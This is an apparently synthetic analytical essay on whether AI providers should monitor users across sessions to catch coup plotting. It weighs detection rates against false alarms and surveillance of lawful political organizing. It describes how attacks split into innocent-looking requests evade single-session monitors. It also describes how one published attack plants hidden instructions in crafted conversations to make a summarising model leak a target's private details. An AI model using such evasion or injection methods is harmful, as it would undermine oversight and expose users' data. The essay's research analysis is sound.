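# Monitoring AI Users to Catch Power Grabs, and the Power That Monitoring Confers

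## Why divided-up power grabs lead to recording everyone's political work

Cross-user monitoring means comparing records from many sessions and accounts of an AI system to find a purpose that no single conversation shows. Providers, the companies that run AI systems, already use it against fraud, hacking and covert propaganda. Some researchers want providers and governments to monitor AI use for power grabs as well. A power grab is an attempt to gain or keep political power by illegitimate means, such as a coup, a stolen election or the unlawful suppression of opponents.

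The worry behind these proposals is that AI removes an old obstacle to seizing power, the need for other people's help. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and points out that even dictators have depended on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse. The report is mainly about future systems that could replace those people outright. But the problem already exists in a milder form, because a plotter who once had to trust an aide, a lawyer and a press officer with parts of the plan can now give much of those people's desk work to a chatbot.

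### How a plan disappears into ordinary requests

Suppose a faction has lost an election but intends to stay in government. It needs to know which officials will obey, find a legal pretext, and control what people hear in the first hours. One member asks an AI system to sort a spreadsheet of ministry staff by how loyally each has backed the minister. Another, using a different account, asks for a legal memo on the emergency powers a head of government can use without a vote in parliament. A third asks for a schedule of text messages to regional coordinators, starting at 4 a.m.

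People plotting a power grab ask for much the same things as ministers' advisers, constitutional lawyers and election campaigns. When a plotter and a lawyer word a request identically, a filter that has only the request as input must treat them alike. A better filter doesn't help, because none of the documents requested shows who will combine them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for divided-up misuse in general, better classification of the current request cannot resolve this ambiguity, which pushes defenders towards linking the identities behind requests. Forethought's report reaches a similar view of coups. Some of the work involved is continuous with legal activity such as lobbying, and some patterns may become apparent only over many sessions.

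A human aide who handled all three tasks would probably become suspicious. An AI session usually begins with no knowledge of the other sessions, while the user remembers them all. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, treat this asymmetry as the root of the problem.

Real operators are often careless, which makes them easier to catch than this example suggests. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to do a routine office task, editing status reports, but the reports were about covert influence operations against adversaries at home and abroad. The user also asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how the company's investigators then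 found online activity consistent with some of the user's tactics, aimed at dissidents and critics around the world as well as people in China. This user included the purpose in the requests, but someone who had removed the names and aims from the text before asking for an edit would have given the investigators much less to start from.

### Four widths of view

A provider that wants to find a hidden operation, meaning a set of sessions or accounts that serve one concealed goal, can look at one session, at one account, at many accounts on its own service, or at several providers together. Each step outward calls for more records, of five kinds:

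- Content data: what the user wrote and what the AI answered.
- Non-content data: facts about the account, such as name, email address, payment details and login times.
- Safety scores: numbers that an automated classifier gives a conversation for how suspicious it looks.
- Numerical representations of text, or embeddings: lists of numbers that a model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A computer can then find related conversations without searching for particular words.
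- Group summaries: short descriptions of what a whole set of conversations has in common.

| Width of view | What the monitor compares | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One session | Messages within a single conversation | Content data while the conversation lasts, and a safety score |
| One account | All conversations under one user ID | Content data, or a running list drawn from it, that survives from one session to the next |
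| Many accounts, one provider | Conversations of different users | Safety scores and embeddings for all traffic, group summaries, content data for the suspicious part, non-content data to link accounts |
| Several providers | Users or operations that touch more than one company | Identifiers, reports or summaries that companies pass to each other or to a central body |

Most safety filters examine one session at a time. This is the least intrusive arrangement, because the provider could in principle delete each conversation as soon as the filter has scored it. But it fails when someone divides a power grab across many sessions.

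Isak and Dressman's detector tracks each account separately. Experts first list the components each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model identifies which of those components the AI's answers supplied, and the detector adds them to a running inventory for that user ID. It flags the account once the inventory covers enough of any listed attack. In tests on phishing and improvised weapons, this caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% when sessions were judged individually. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) contains a similar result for a simpler defence that takes the same user's earlier queries into account.

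The inventory finds only attacks whose components somebody has listed in advance, and an inventory for a coup would have to include things like staff lists and memos on emergency powers. It also fails against anyone who opens a second account. Isak and Dressman suggest that countering this would take identifiers that are harder to multiply, such as payment instruments, device fingerprints or IP addresses. These identifiers are non-content data, and they tie the record more firmly to a person.

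*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares different users' traffic directly. The system gives every request a suspicion score and an embedding, then places it in the nearest existing cluster, or in a new one if none is close enough. It stores the more suspicious entries in each cluster. When a request scores high, or when several moderately suspicious entries accumulate in one cluster, a second language model reads the related material from different accounts together and decides whether to refuse. Brown and colleagues tested this on cyberattacks, where a monitor limited to one context caught their divided-up attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack. They also cite a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets by breaking the work into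 innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic found them by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Group summaries can also cover the same breadth of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues' *Clio* (2024), an Anthropic system that groups conversations by topic and use, found coordinated misuse that was invisible in any individual conversation. In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes summarising interactions one by one and then in aggregate. Its example is a request to click a button on a website, which could be someone testing a page or one of thousands of clicks that defraud an advertiser.

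Even this leaves a gap, since an operation can use more than one company's AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different points in their work. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, de Mello Barreto (2025) adds that banned users can move elsewhere, and sees a need for central reporting so that other developers learn of the risk. He also considers compulsory record-keeping modeled on American bank law, which requires banks to record their customers' identities and transactions.

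A provider that wants to catch divided-up power grabs can't keep records only of suspicious people. Isak and Dressman explain that the significance of a harmless-looking piece depends on what the same user obtains later, so a system that discards material as it goes has to classify each piece too early. In Brown and colleagues' design, the second model reads very little and about 99% of traffic passes with almost no delay, but everyone's traffic is still scored and embedded. A system like this aimed at power grabs would have to keep, in some form, the political work of everyone who uses the service.

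### Who has proposed monitoring against power grabs

Forethought's 2025 report makes the most far-reaching proposals. It recommends that AI companies log activity systematically and later review it for patterns, using context about each user's role and duties. This would supplement refusals and real-time filters. Where only a few people can use a powerful capability, Forethought wants companies to save logs and transcripts and share them with several trusted parties, such as company boards, auditors and legislators from more than one political party. It also wants AI systems to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup.

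A later list, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, calls for comprehensive logging of government AI use, with the logs counting as federal records, and for automated flags that go to courts or congressional committees. In *AI-enabled power grabs*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours asks more narrowly for "sophisticated monitoring" of how people inside the leading AI companies use their own systems, and for limits on access to versions that follow any instruction.

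These proposals are mostly designed for insiders. A reviewer can check an engineer's or an official's requests against a job description, but the context that Forethought relies on is missing when a member of the public asks about emergency powers. Yet conspirators in a ministry can buy ordinary subscriptions, and monitoring only official accounts would encourage them to do so. The case for monitoring insiders therefore extends to monitoring the general public.

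Providers already police those accounts for some political purposes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists preventing authoritarian regimes from using AI to "amass power and control their citizens" among the company's aims, and reports that it has disrupted over 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes bans on two more clusters of accounts, likely from China. These are comparatively easy decisions for an American company. A domestic dispute over who the lawful government is would be much harder to judge, and a defence against power grabs would matter most during such a dispute.

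### Lawful opposition and the people who can demand the records

Even when a monitor has found all the pieces of a power grab, they don't add up to something that is harmful whoever assembles it, as the pieces of a phishing kit do. Cross-user monitoring looks for coordination, and political organizing consists largely of coordination. A union federation planning a general strike, for example, needs a list of workplaces sorted by support, a legal memo on emergency powers (because the government may use them against the strikers) and a schedule of messages for the first morning. Its staff work towards one goal from many accounts, and they may have good reasons to keep the date secret.

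This problem has a partial solution for other kinds of misuse. De Mello Barreto, who writes about biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, suggests that automated scanning could look only for a short list of catastrophic indicators. It is hard to see what such a list would include for coups, beyond the crudest requests.

The other half of the difficulty is who ends up with the records. Forethought names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. An AI executive may already have the logs, and a head of state directs agencies that can legally demand them. 80,000 Hours describes one path to a power grab in which leaders use surveillance to subdue the opposition. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, lists mass surveillance and targeted repression among the ways AI could disempower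 a majority.

Forethought and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* both concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards. Forethought replies that some safeguards can't be undone without other people's consent, and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only if nothing blocks them. That is a fair defence of refusal rules or of splitting up military command, but it works less well for logs of political work. Abolishing a refusal rule only ends the protection it gave, whereas a leader who captures a log can use it to identify the opposition and has a strong reason to keep it running.

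Providers may also have the fewest records where the danger of a power grab is greatest. Forethought observes that government contracts often require zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep what officials ask. A provider may therefore have a full record of the strike committee's requests for a month and none of the ministry's. Forethought calls for government logging to correct this. In the same list, it recommends secure communication and privacy tools to protect organizers from the state, and admits that these tools can also shield collusion.

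### A hypothetical provider

A hypothetical example puts numbers on these problems. A provider handles 10 million politics-related conversations a month. Five operations are each working towards a power grab, and each spreads 200 of these conversations over 20 accounts. Together they use 100 accounts and have 1,000 conversations, or one in every 10,000 of the politics-related total.

A monitor that reviews one session at a time has a single conversation to judge. If the operation divides its work evenly among its accounts, a monitor that reviews one account at a time has ten, or a twentieth of the plan. The monitor can examine all 200 only by comparing accounts, and it then has to pick them out from 9,999,000 innocent conversations. If the operation splits its work equally between this provider and a competitor, each service has only 100 of the conversations.

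A lawful coalition is using the same service to organize a general strike. Its 40 staff, twice the number of accounts in an operation, are working on lists, legal questions and message schedules. Their conversations are among the 9,999,000 innocent ones, but few of the others look so much like the work of an operation.

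## Estimating what cross-user monitoring catches and whom it flags by mistake

How well cross-user monitoring would serve the hypothetical provider depends on its recall, the share of hidden operations it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of innocent conversations it flags. There seem to be no published figures for either when the target is a power grab. The nearest substitute is the cyberattack experiment in which Brown and colleagues measured both for a monitor that compares different users' traffic.

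### How suspicion builds up in a cluster

The monitor extends an earlier defence. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, the system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from one user's history and judged them together. Brown and colleagues keep a similar list for each topic instead of each user, since an attacker can open new accounts. Their monitor handles every request in four steps:

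1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Another model computes an embedding of the same text.
2. The monitor compares this embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, which is roughly the average of the embeddings already in it. To measure similarity, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If the request joins a cluster, it pulls the centre slightly towards itself.
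3. The monitor ranks the suspicious entries stored in the cluster, leaving out duplicates, and adds up the few highest scores.
4. If that total passes a threshold and enough entries are suspicious in their own right, a further language model reads the worst entries from the cluster together. The same thing happens if the new request has a high score by itself. The model answers "allow" or "deny", and a denial means that the system refuses the request.

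The second step makes the monitor fast enough for live traffic, because there are far fewer clusters than past conversations. Sorting all the stored conversations from scratch, as Clio does for its summaries, would take too long.

Suppose a provider adapted this system to politics, set the threshold at 2 and added up the top five scores. A single request for a memo on emergency powers, with a score of 0.45, would fall below the threshold. If four more people made similar requests with the same score, the total would be 2.25 and the last model would read all five requests. The five people could be conspirators or law students assigned the same essay.

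Unlike in the earlier design, whether a person comes under suspicion here depends on what strangers have asked as well as on that person's own history. The total counts only the highest scores, so it can't fall as new requests arrive unless the provider deletes old entries, and a popular topic will tend to reach the threshold eventually. Brown and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when six people who knew fully how the monitor worked spent two months attacking it. Ambiguous entries stayed in the clusters too long and caused many false alarms, which is one reason the final version removes duplicates and ranks the remaining entries.

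### What the monitor caught

To create the attacks, the researchers gave a hacking exercise to a weaker AI model and let it delegate the work to a stronger one, GPT-5.2, in a series of fresh conversations. The weaker model described each piece as ordinary engineering. The monitor had access to these conversations but not the overall plan. The researchers then hid 50 of these attacks in innocent traffic from coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test with five samples of that traffic.

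With 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one, the cross-user monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and a monitor that reads one conversation at a time caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. With ten innocent conversations for every harmful one, the cross-user monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2%, depending on its settings, at false-positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%. The single-conversation monitor caught 75.0% at a false-positive rate of 2.72%.

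Comparing users therefore brought a modest gain of roughly ten percentage points. Both monitors did worse when there was more innocent traffic, and Brown and colleagues report that the cross-user monitor's advantage narrows as that traffic grows very large. Accepting more mistakes could raise recall. At 100 to one, a more sensitive setting of the cross-user monitor caught 85.0% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.30% of innocent conversations, while the single-conversation monitor had to wrongly flag 9.01% to catch as many attacks.

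An attack counts as caught in these figures if the monitor refuses any of its requests, whereas the false-positive rate is the share of individual innocent conversations flagged. A recall of 65.8% therefore doesn't mean that the monitor flagged 65.8% of the harmful conversations. The recall figure is also based on only 50 attacks, so a different set could easily have changed it by several points. The researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently careful operation can still escape detection.

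### Early flags and refused requests

A monitor that catches an operation may still flag it too early or too late. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested both whether and when monitors flag misuse. Their collection, published in October, has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In one large group of transcripts, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests within a single conversation. The benchmark marks a window in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first harmful commitment until it carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside that window.

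Most of the monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the divided-up attacks, with a false-positive rate of at most 10%. But the first flag fell inside the window in only 14% to 50% of cases. Nearly all the other first flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of the early flags and found one where the conversation had contained nothing harmful up to that point.

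An early flag is useful for stopping a coup before it starts, but the preparatory steps of a power grab, such as staff lists and legal memos, are mostly lawful political work. A monitor that flags these steps will flag everyone who takes them. The 10% allowance for mistakes is also far too high for this purpose, since it would let the hypothetical provider flag a million innocent conversations a month.

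The benchmark also includes conversations in which the AI refuses to help. When it refused at the first harmful step, monitors built on most of the models still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as mistakes because the AI did no harm. A provider looking for plotters might disagree, since a refused request for help with a coup is still a clue, but it would then be flagging people for what they asked about.

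These timing results are rougher than the detection results. One AI model wrote all the agents' replies, and other models marked where the harm began. When two models marked the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message about two-thirds of the time.

### Applying the rates to ten million conversations

The hypothetical provider handles 10 million political conversations a month, and all but 1,000 are innocent. If the monitor performed as it did in the 100-to-one test, it would catch about three of the five operations (65.8% of five is 3.3) and wrongly flag 1.47% of the innocent conversations, or about 147,000 a month.

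The share of correct flags depends on how much of each operation the monitor finds. Because one refusal is enough for an operation to count as caught, there might be only three correct flags in the whole month. A much more generous assumption is that the monitor flags all 200 conversations of every operation it catches:

- Correct flags: 5 × 0.658 × 200 = 658
- Wrong flags: 0.0147 × 9,999,000 ≈ 147,000
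- Share of flags that are correct: 658 ÷ (658 + 147,000) ≈ 0.45%, or about one in 224

For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than 658 of the 9,999,000 innocent conversations. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.007%, or one in about 15,000, which is about 1/220 of the rate in the experiment.

| Monitor | False-positive rate | Operations caught, out of five | Innocent conversations flagged per month | Flags that are correct, at best |
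|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation at a time | 1.47% | 2.8 | 147,000 | 1 in 268 |
| Cross-user | 1.47% | 3.3 | 147,000 | 1 in 224 |
| Cross-user, more sensitive | 4.30% | 4.3 | 430,000 | 1 in 507 |
| Cross-user, with the false-positive rate cut to 0.05% | 0.05% | 3.3 (assumed) | 5,000 | 1 in 9 |
| Cross-user, with half the flags correct | 0.0066% | 3.3 (assumed) | 658 | 1 in 2 |

The more sensitive setting catches about one more operation, at a cost of 283,000 more innocent conversations.

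People who build security software have known about this problem for decades. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces it to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, who argued that a detector of rare intrusions is useful only if its false-alarm rate is very low. In 2022, most machine-learning detectors still wrongly flagged around one innocent event in a hundred, and only exceptional ones reached one in a thousand. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which describes a detector of malicious computer commands, repeats Axelsson's medical illustration. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test has a 1% false-positive rate, only about one in a hundred people who test positive has the disease, even if the test never misses a case. The detector's developers got far more false alarms than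 they expected, and only later worked out that this was because real attacks were rare.

For the same reason, a high success rate in the laboratory can mislead. In Isak and Dressman's tests, 96.2% of the flags from the detector that judged sessions individually were correct. But the test set was balanced. If half the cases were attacks, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the innocent ones. With those error rates and one attack in every 10,000 cases, only about one flag in 400 would be correct.

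Much lower rates are possible in some fields. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and flags 0.05% of real traffic. That is still about seven times too high for half the flags in the example to be correct. A rate of 0.05% would also be harder to achieve in political monitoring. It is a share of all Claude conversations in the trial, most of which presumably had nothing to do with weapons, while the hypothetical provider's 10 million conversations are all political. The Anthropic system also reads one conversation at a time, so it doesn't have to work out who is cooperating with whom.

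It would also be hard to prove that a monitor's false alarm rate was as low as 0.007%. Even with no false alarms, a tester would need about 43,000 conversations known to be innocent to conclude this with 95% confidence. Brown and colleagues give an example of a test stream with 27,200 innocent conversations.

The estimate of 147,000 depends on several assumptions, most of which make the monitor look better. There may be far fewer than five operations a month. If there were only one, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0013% for half the flags to be correct. The estimate also takes rates measured on traffic where about one conversation in a hundred was harmful and applies them to traffic where one in 10,000 is. Recall may drop further at that ratio, since it had already dropped when the tests went from ten harmless conversations per harmful one to 100. However, the provider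 could make fewer mistakes by choosing a stricter setting than any the researchers reported, though it would also catch fewer operations.

False alarms may also cluster among certain users, so that the 147,000 flagged conversations come from fewer people. If they were spread evenly, someone with ten political conversations a month would have about a 14% chance of at least one flag. The 40 staff of the lawful strike coalition, with ten conversations each, could expect about six flags in total. That estimate also assumes that the monitor treats the coalition like everyone else.

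### From hacking to politics

The hacking experiment had a clear target because Brown and colleagues told the monitor to treat the exploits in hacking exercises as forbidden and to allow ordinary programming and defensive security work. They chose this rule for the test and don't argue that providers should refuse such exercises. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) calls detection across sessions "meaningless without a reference policy" and supplies one for each test case, a short statement of what a particular AI agent may and may not do. For instance, a financial adviser agent may discuss legal investments but must not make trades.

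A company can write such rules for its own software, but it can't write them for a country's politics without taking sides, because people disagree during a power grab about who is acting lawfully. A memo arguing that the government may postpone an election could be part of a coup or a correct reading of the constitution in wartime. The provider could tell the monitor to look for plans to keep power unlawfully, but then a language model has to settle the constitutional dispute. If the monitor looks for plans involving emergency powers instead, it will flag the lawyers on both sides.

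The innocent traffic also differs. Brown and colleagues used mostly programming and web tasks, so their 1.47% is an average over people whose work was largely unlike the attacks. We can infer little from it about the error rate for people whose lawful work closely resembles an attack, as the strike coalition's resembles a power grab.

Sun and colleagues studied that harder situation. They collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of computer code that their attacks needed, and allowed each monitor to refuse at most 1% of these lookalikes and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Within those limits, an adapted version of the Brown monitor stopped no attacks. Even an idealised monitor with perfect information about what each request contributed to an attack could stop every attack only by refusing about 22% of the lookalikes. If the same rate applied to the strike coalition, the monitor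 would flag about 90 of its 400 conversations instead of six. The tasks were synthetic and the adapted monitor differed from the original, so these results point to a risk but don't predict how monitors would perform in practice.

The analysis also implies that a monitor can do better when innocent users keep coming back in groups it recognises, because it can learn to let them through. This might benefit an old trade union with a long-standing business account, but it would not help a protest movement that began last week. A monitor that let familiar organisations through would concentrate its false alarms on new ones.

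Repetition across accounts may be weaker evidence of a power grab than of hacking. In the Brown system, the model that reads across accounts is told that repeated offensive steps in several sessions are strong evidence of misuse. In tests, the system flagged harmful requests more often as related material accumulated in other sessions. That makes sense for hacking, because it is odd for many accounts to work on the same break-in. But in the week before a disputed election, thousands of strangers may ask about recounts and emergency powers, and any organisation trying to get people onto the streets will ask for many versions of the same message.

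Azarafrooz's results suggest that giving a language model all the text wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. When the attack was visible only across sessions, a model that received the complete message log had about half the recall it had on easier cases, and so did a model that judged each session separately. The tests used 54 scenarios in each set and models from one company, and Azarafrooz presents the results as a first indication.

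Providers do find large groups of coordinated accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic connected the accounts mainly through technical data such as IP addresses, and in one case also through shared payment methods and synchronised timing. The volume of use, which averaged nearly 700 exchanges per account, was another sign. An account in one of the hypothetical operations has only ten conversations a month, so the monitor would have to rely more on signs such as a common payment card or a burst of activity at the same hour. Those signs would also appear in any union office with a group subscription. Anthropic gives no figures for the operations it missed or the customers it wrongly suspected.

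OpenAI has also had successes against covert political work. In June 2026 it banned accounts, likely from China, that had posted, among other things, claims that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. Many Americans were sincerely making the same claim, and OpenAI calls the argument "a legitimate debate". Much of the help the operators wanted was clerical. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), they asked ChatGPT to extract usernames, format data for worksheets and polish work reports.

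Unlike other critics of data centres, these operators pretended to be someone else. A provider can forbid fake identities and forged documents without deciding who should govern, and it could probably detect them by adapting many of the methods used against hackers. This monitoring would catch a power grab that relied on such tricks, but it would be much less likely to catch a minister's staff who use their own names while planning to stay in office illegally.

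Even when a monitor correctly identifies an operation, some of the people in it may be innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a fake research centre through which Russian operators tried to influence politics in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently had no idea whom they were working for and did their research in good faith. A monitor that linked everyone who worked on the centre's projects would have grouped these employees with their employers. A clerk who sorts a staff list for a plotting minister could be in the same position, so some of the 658 correct flags in the example may fall on people who unknowingly helped a real operation.

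### The case for flagging anyway

Someone who favours monitoring could accept all these numbers and still think it worthwhile. A flag can prompt a person to take a look without leading to a refusal, a ban or a call to the police, and if one look in 45,000 uncovers a coup early, the rest may be justified. Security teams often reason this way. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* recommends accepting more false alarms and having human analysts sift them, because a stricter detector would miss more real attacks. An earlier version of the weapons classifier described by Cunningham and colleagues relied on similar logic. Its first stage used little compute and passed about 10% of traffic to a better second stage. The first stage's frequent errors were tolerable because users noticed nothing unless the second stage agreed.

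The provider can at least afford these reviews. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each conversation, 147,000 of them take about 12,000 hours, or a month's work for about 80 people. The reviews would still be worth paying for if power grabs were much rarer than in the example. Suppose there is one serious attempt in ten years. The provider would review nearly 18 million innocent conversations for a two-in-three chance of catching it. At $3 a review, this would cost about $53 million, which is very little compared with the damage a successful coup can do.

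But the $53 million pays for strangers to read people's political work 18 million times. Pramod and colleagues point out that a monitor is "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and human review adds to that surveillance even when the reviewers clear everyone.

The reply also depends on reviewers being able to tell true flags from innocent ones. For half the remaining suspects to be real, reviewers would have to clear all but one in 220 of the innocent flags without dismissing any of the true ones. They can't do this by reading conversations one at a time, because the memo on emergency powers that got through the filter would look innocent to a person too. They need to see related conversations from several accounts together. This could reduce the workload, to about 2,900 files a month if the flags came in groups of 50. But each file would show a reviewer how a group of people,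 most of them uninvolved in any plot, were working on the same political problem.

Reviewers also get little chance to learn from their mistakes. After a suspected hack, an investigator can ask the target whether anyone broke in. If a provider flags a group and no coup follows, the provider may have frightened off real plotters or interrupted a lawful campaign, and often nobody will be able to tell which. Sun and colleagues make the same point about automatic blocking, which doesn't reveal whether the blocked person was an attacker.

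The reviews would also burden some flagged users more than others. A reviewer can clear the law students in a minute, once it is obvious they are all answering the same essay question. The strike coalition will take longer, because its lists, memo and message schedule could also be preparations for a coup. A conscientious reviewer who couldn't rule out a plot would have good reason to leave the file open until the strike was over.

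## Deciding whose work to record and in what form

A provider can keep less of innocent people's work on file by monitoring fewer people or by keeping records that reveal less about each of them.

### Whom to monitor

A provider could monitor the whole public, only accounts with unusually strong access, or only government bodies and AI companies' own staff. A smaller population produces fewer false alarms, and this helps as long as the plotters are in it. Suppose officials and AI staff account for 100,000 of the hypothetical provider's 10 million political conversations, and for two of the five operations. The error rates are those of the hacking experiment, and the monitor again flags every conversation of an operation it catches:

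- Correct flags: 2 × 0.658 × 200 ≈ 263
- Wrong flags: 0.0147 × 99,600 ≈ 1,464
- Share of flags that are correct: 263 ÷ 1,727 ≈ 15%, or about one in seven

For the whole public, the share was one in 224. The real share for officials would probably be worse than one in seven, because memos on emergency powers are part of some officials' jobs. At the 22% rate that Sun and colleagues calculated for innocent lookalikes, about one flag in 56 would be correct, and the provider would wrongly flag about 22,000 conversations a month, still far fewer than 147,000.

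As a middle course, a provider could log only accounts with unusually strong access, such as those that use a version of the system that follows any instruction or that run thousands of AI agents at once. It could make logging a condition of access, so that users know about it when they sign up. This would guard against power grabs that use future systems able to replace soldiers and civil servants, but it would miss a faction that can do its desk work with an ordinary subscription.

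### What government and business contracts allow

A provider that wants to monitor officials needs the agreement of the government, which is also its customer. FedScoop reports that millions of US federal employees have been using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under government-wide purchasing deals. The Claude deal extends the same terms to Congress and the courts, according to the government's purchasing agency, GSA (2025). A log of all government use could therefore include the work of the legislators and judges whose job is to check the executive.

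The provider may not hold the logs. *Cursory analysis of LLMs in the US gov* (2025) lists special government versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the government version of ChatGPT can run in Microsoft's government cloud, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allows its models only in cloud networks. The agency or Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, could keep the logs in such a cloud.

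Outsiders cannot easily tell what the contracts require. The most direct evidence is Forethought's observation that they often demand zero data retention. IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?* (2026) quotes Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, who had seen no clear guidance from the administration on how agencies should integrate AI. Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) calls the American approach regulation by contract and finds it "profoundly inadequate".

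A dispute in early 2026 suggests that a provider would struggle to insist on monitoring. According to the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, the Pentagon said it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose and can't let vendors decide which operations their products may support. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which endangered a contract worth up to $200 million. The dispute was about limits on use, which logging doesn't impose, but a department that rejects a vendor's rules is unlikely to let the vendor's staff read its requests.

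Business customers also have separate terms. Anthropic's privacy policy, in a copy on ConductAtlas, does not cover content that the company processes for them under their own agreements. A large trade union could negotiate such an agreement, but a new protest movement would probably rely on free accounts.

### Whether consumer monitoring favours the government

These arrangements support the argument that a provider that monitors consumer accounts will watch the opposition more closely than the government. The best-documented case is Anthropic's use of Clio, its system for grouping and summarising conversations. Anthropic's safety investigations with Clio cover free and Pro accounts and some of the traffic from customers who connect their own software. They exclude certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. The Clio paper doesn't name these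 organisations, so it is unclear whether they include government bodies.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for unknown risks in the months before the 2024 US elections. A model picked out conversations about politics and voting, Clio grouped them, and staff reviewed the groups. Anthropic's rules banned the use of Claude for campaigning and lobbying, and the search led mainly to action against people who were campaigning in the election. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was general campaign work, such as producing campaign material.

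The usual reply is that people outside government, such as opposition leaders, can also plot coups on consumer accounts, and that a minister's staff can switch to ordinary subscriptions. This is a good reason to expect consumer monitoring to catch some plots, but how many depends on which accounts the plotters use. If four of the five hypothetical operations used exempt government accounts, the monitor would have about a two-in-three chance of catching the fifth, with as many false alarms as before. If officials did half of their plotting on consumer accounts, the monitor could examine only 100 of each operation's 200 conversations and would probably catch fewer operations than the experiment suggests.

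So the reply justifies monitoring some consumer accounts, but not exempting the government. A fairer rule would let a provider search the public's accounts for power grabs only if somebody searches official accounts at least as thoroughly. The Pentagon's position suggests a provider couldn't impose this rule through its contracts, so a legislature would have to impose it. Until then, the case for monitoring AI companies' own staff is much stronger than the case for monitoring the public, and the companies can start monitoring their staff without anyone's permission.

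### How Clio turns conversations into group summaries

If a provider does record the public's political work, it can try to keep only a general description of it. Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, is the most thoroughly documented attempt. It works in five steps:

1. **Extract facets.** A small language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
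2. **Cluster.** Another model turns one of these answers into an embedding. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each embedding to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
3. **Drop small groups.** The system discards any group with too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. **Summarize.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers from each group, along with some from other groups for contrast. It writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
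5. **Audit.** A further model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes any that score below 3. A score of 3 means that the details might narrow the search to a few thousand people.

Anthropic estimated in 2024 that this cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so the hypothetical provider could process all 10 million for only about $4,900 a month.

The published accuracy figures are from 2024, when Clio ran on much older models. In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, it assigned 94% to the right broad topic. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, which a monitor would care about most. Human reviewers found that 96% of 200 summaries of individual conversations were accurate. To test privacy, Anthropic had its auditing model rate 5,000 real conversations at each stage. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations,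 about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. In a separate test on 1,237 examples, the auditing model was right 98% of the time.

### Attacks on Clio's privacy

Those tests didn't include an attacker trying to extract somebody's secrets. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers. Suppose the system drops any group with fewer than 50 conversations. The attacker writes 49 conversations that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions to the summarising model. The system keeps the group only if the target's conversation joins it, and the group's description then reveals the detail the attacker wanted.

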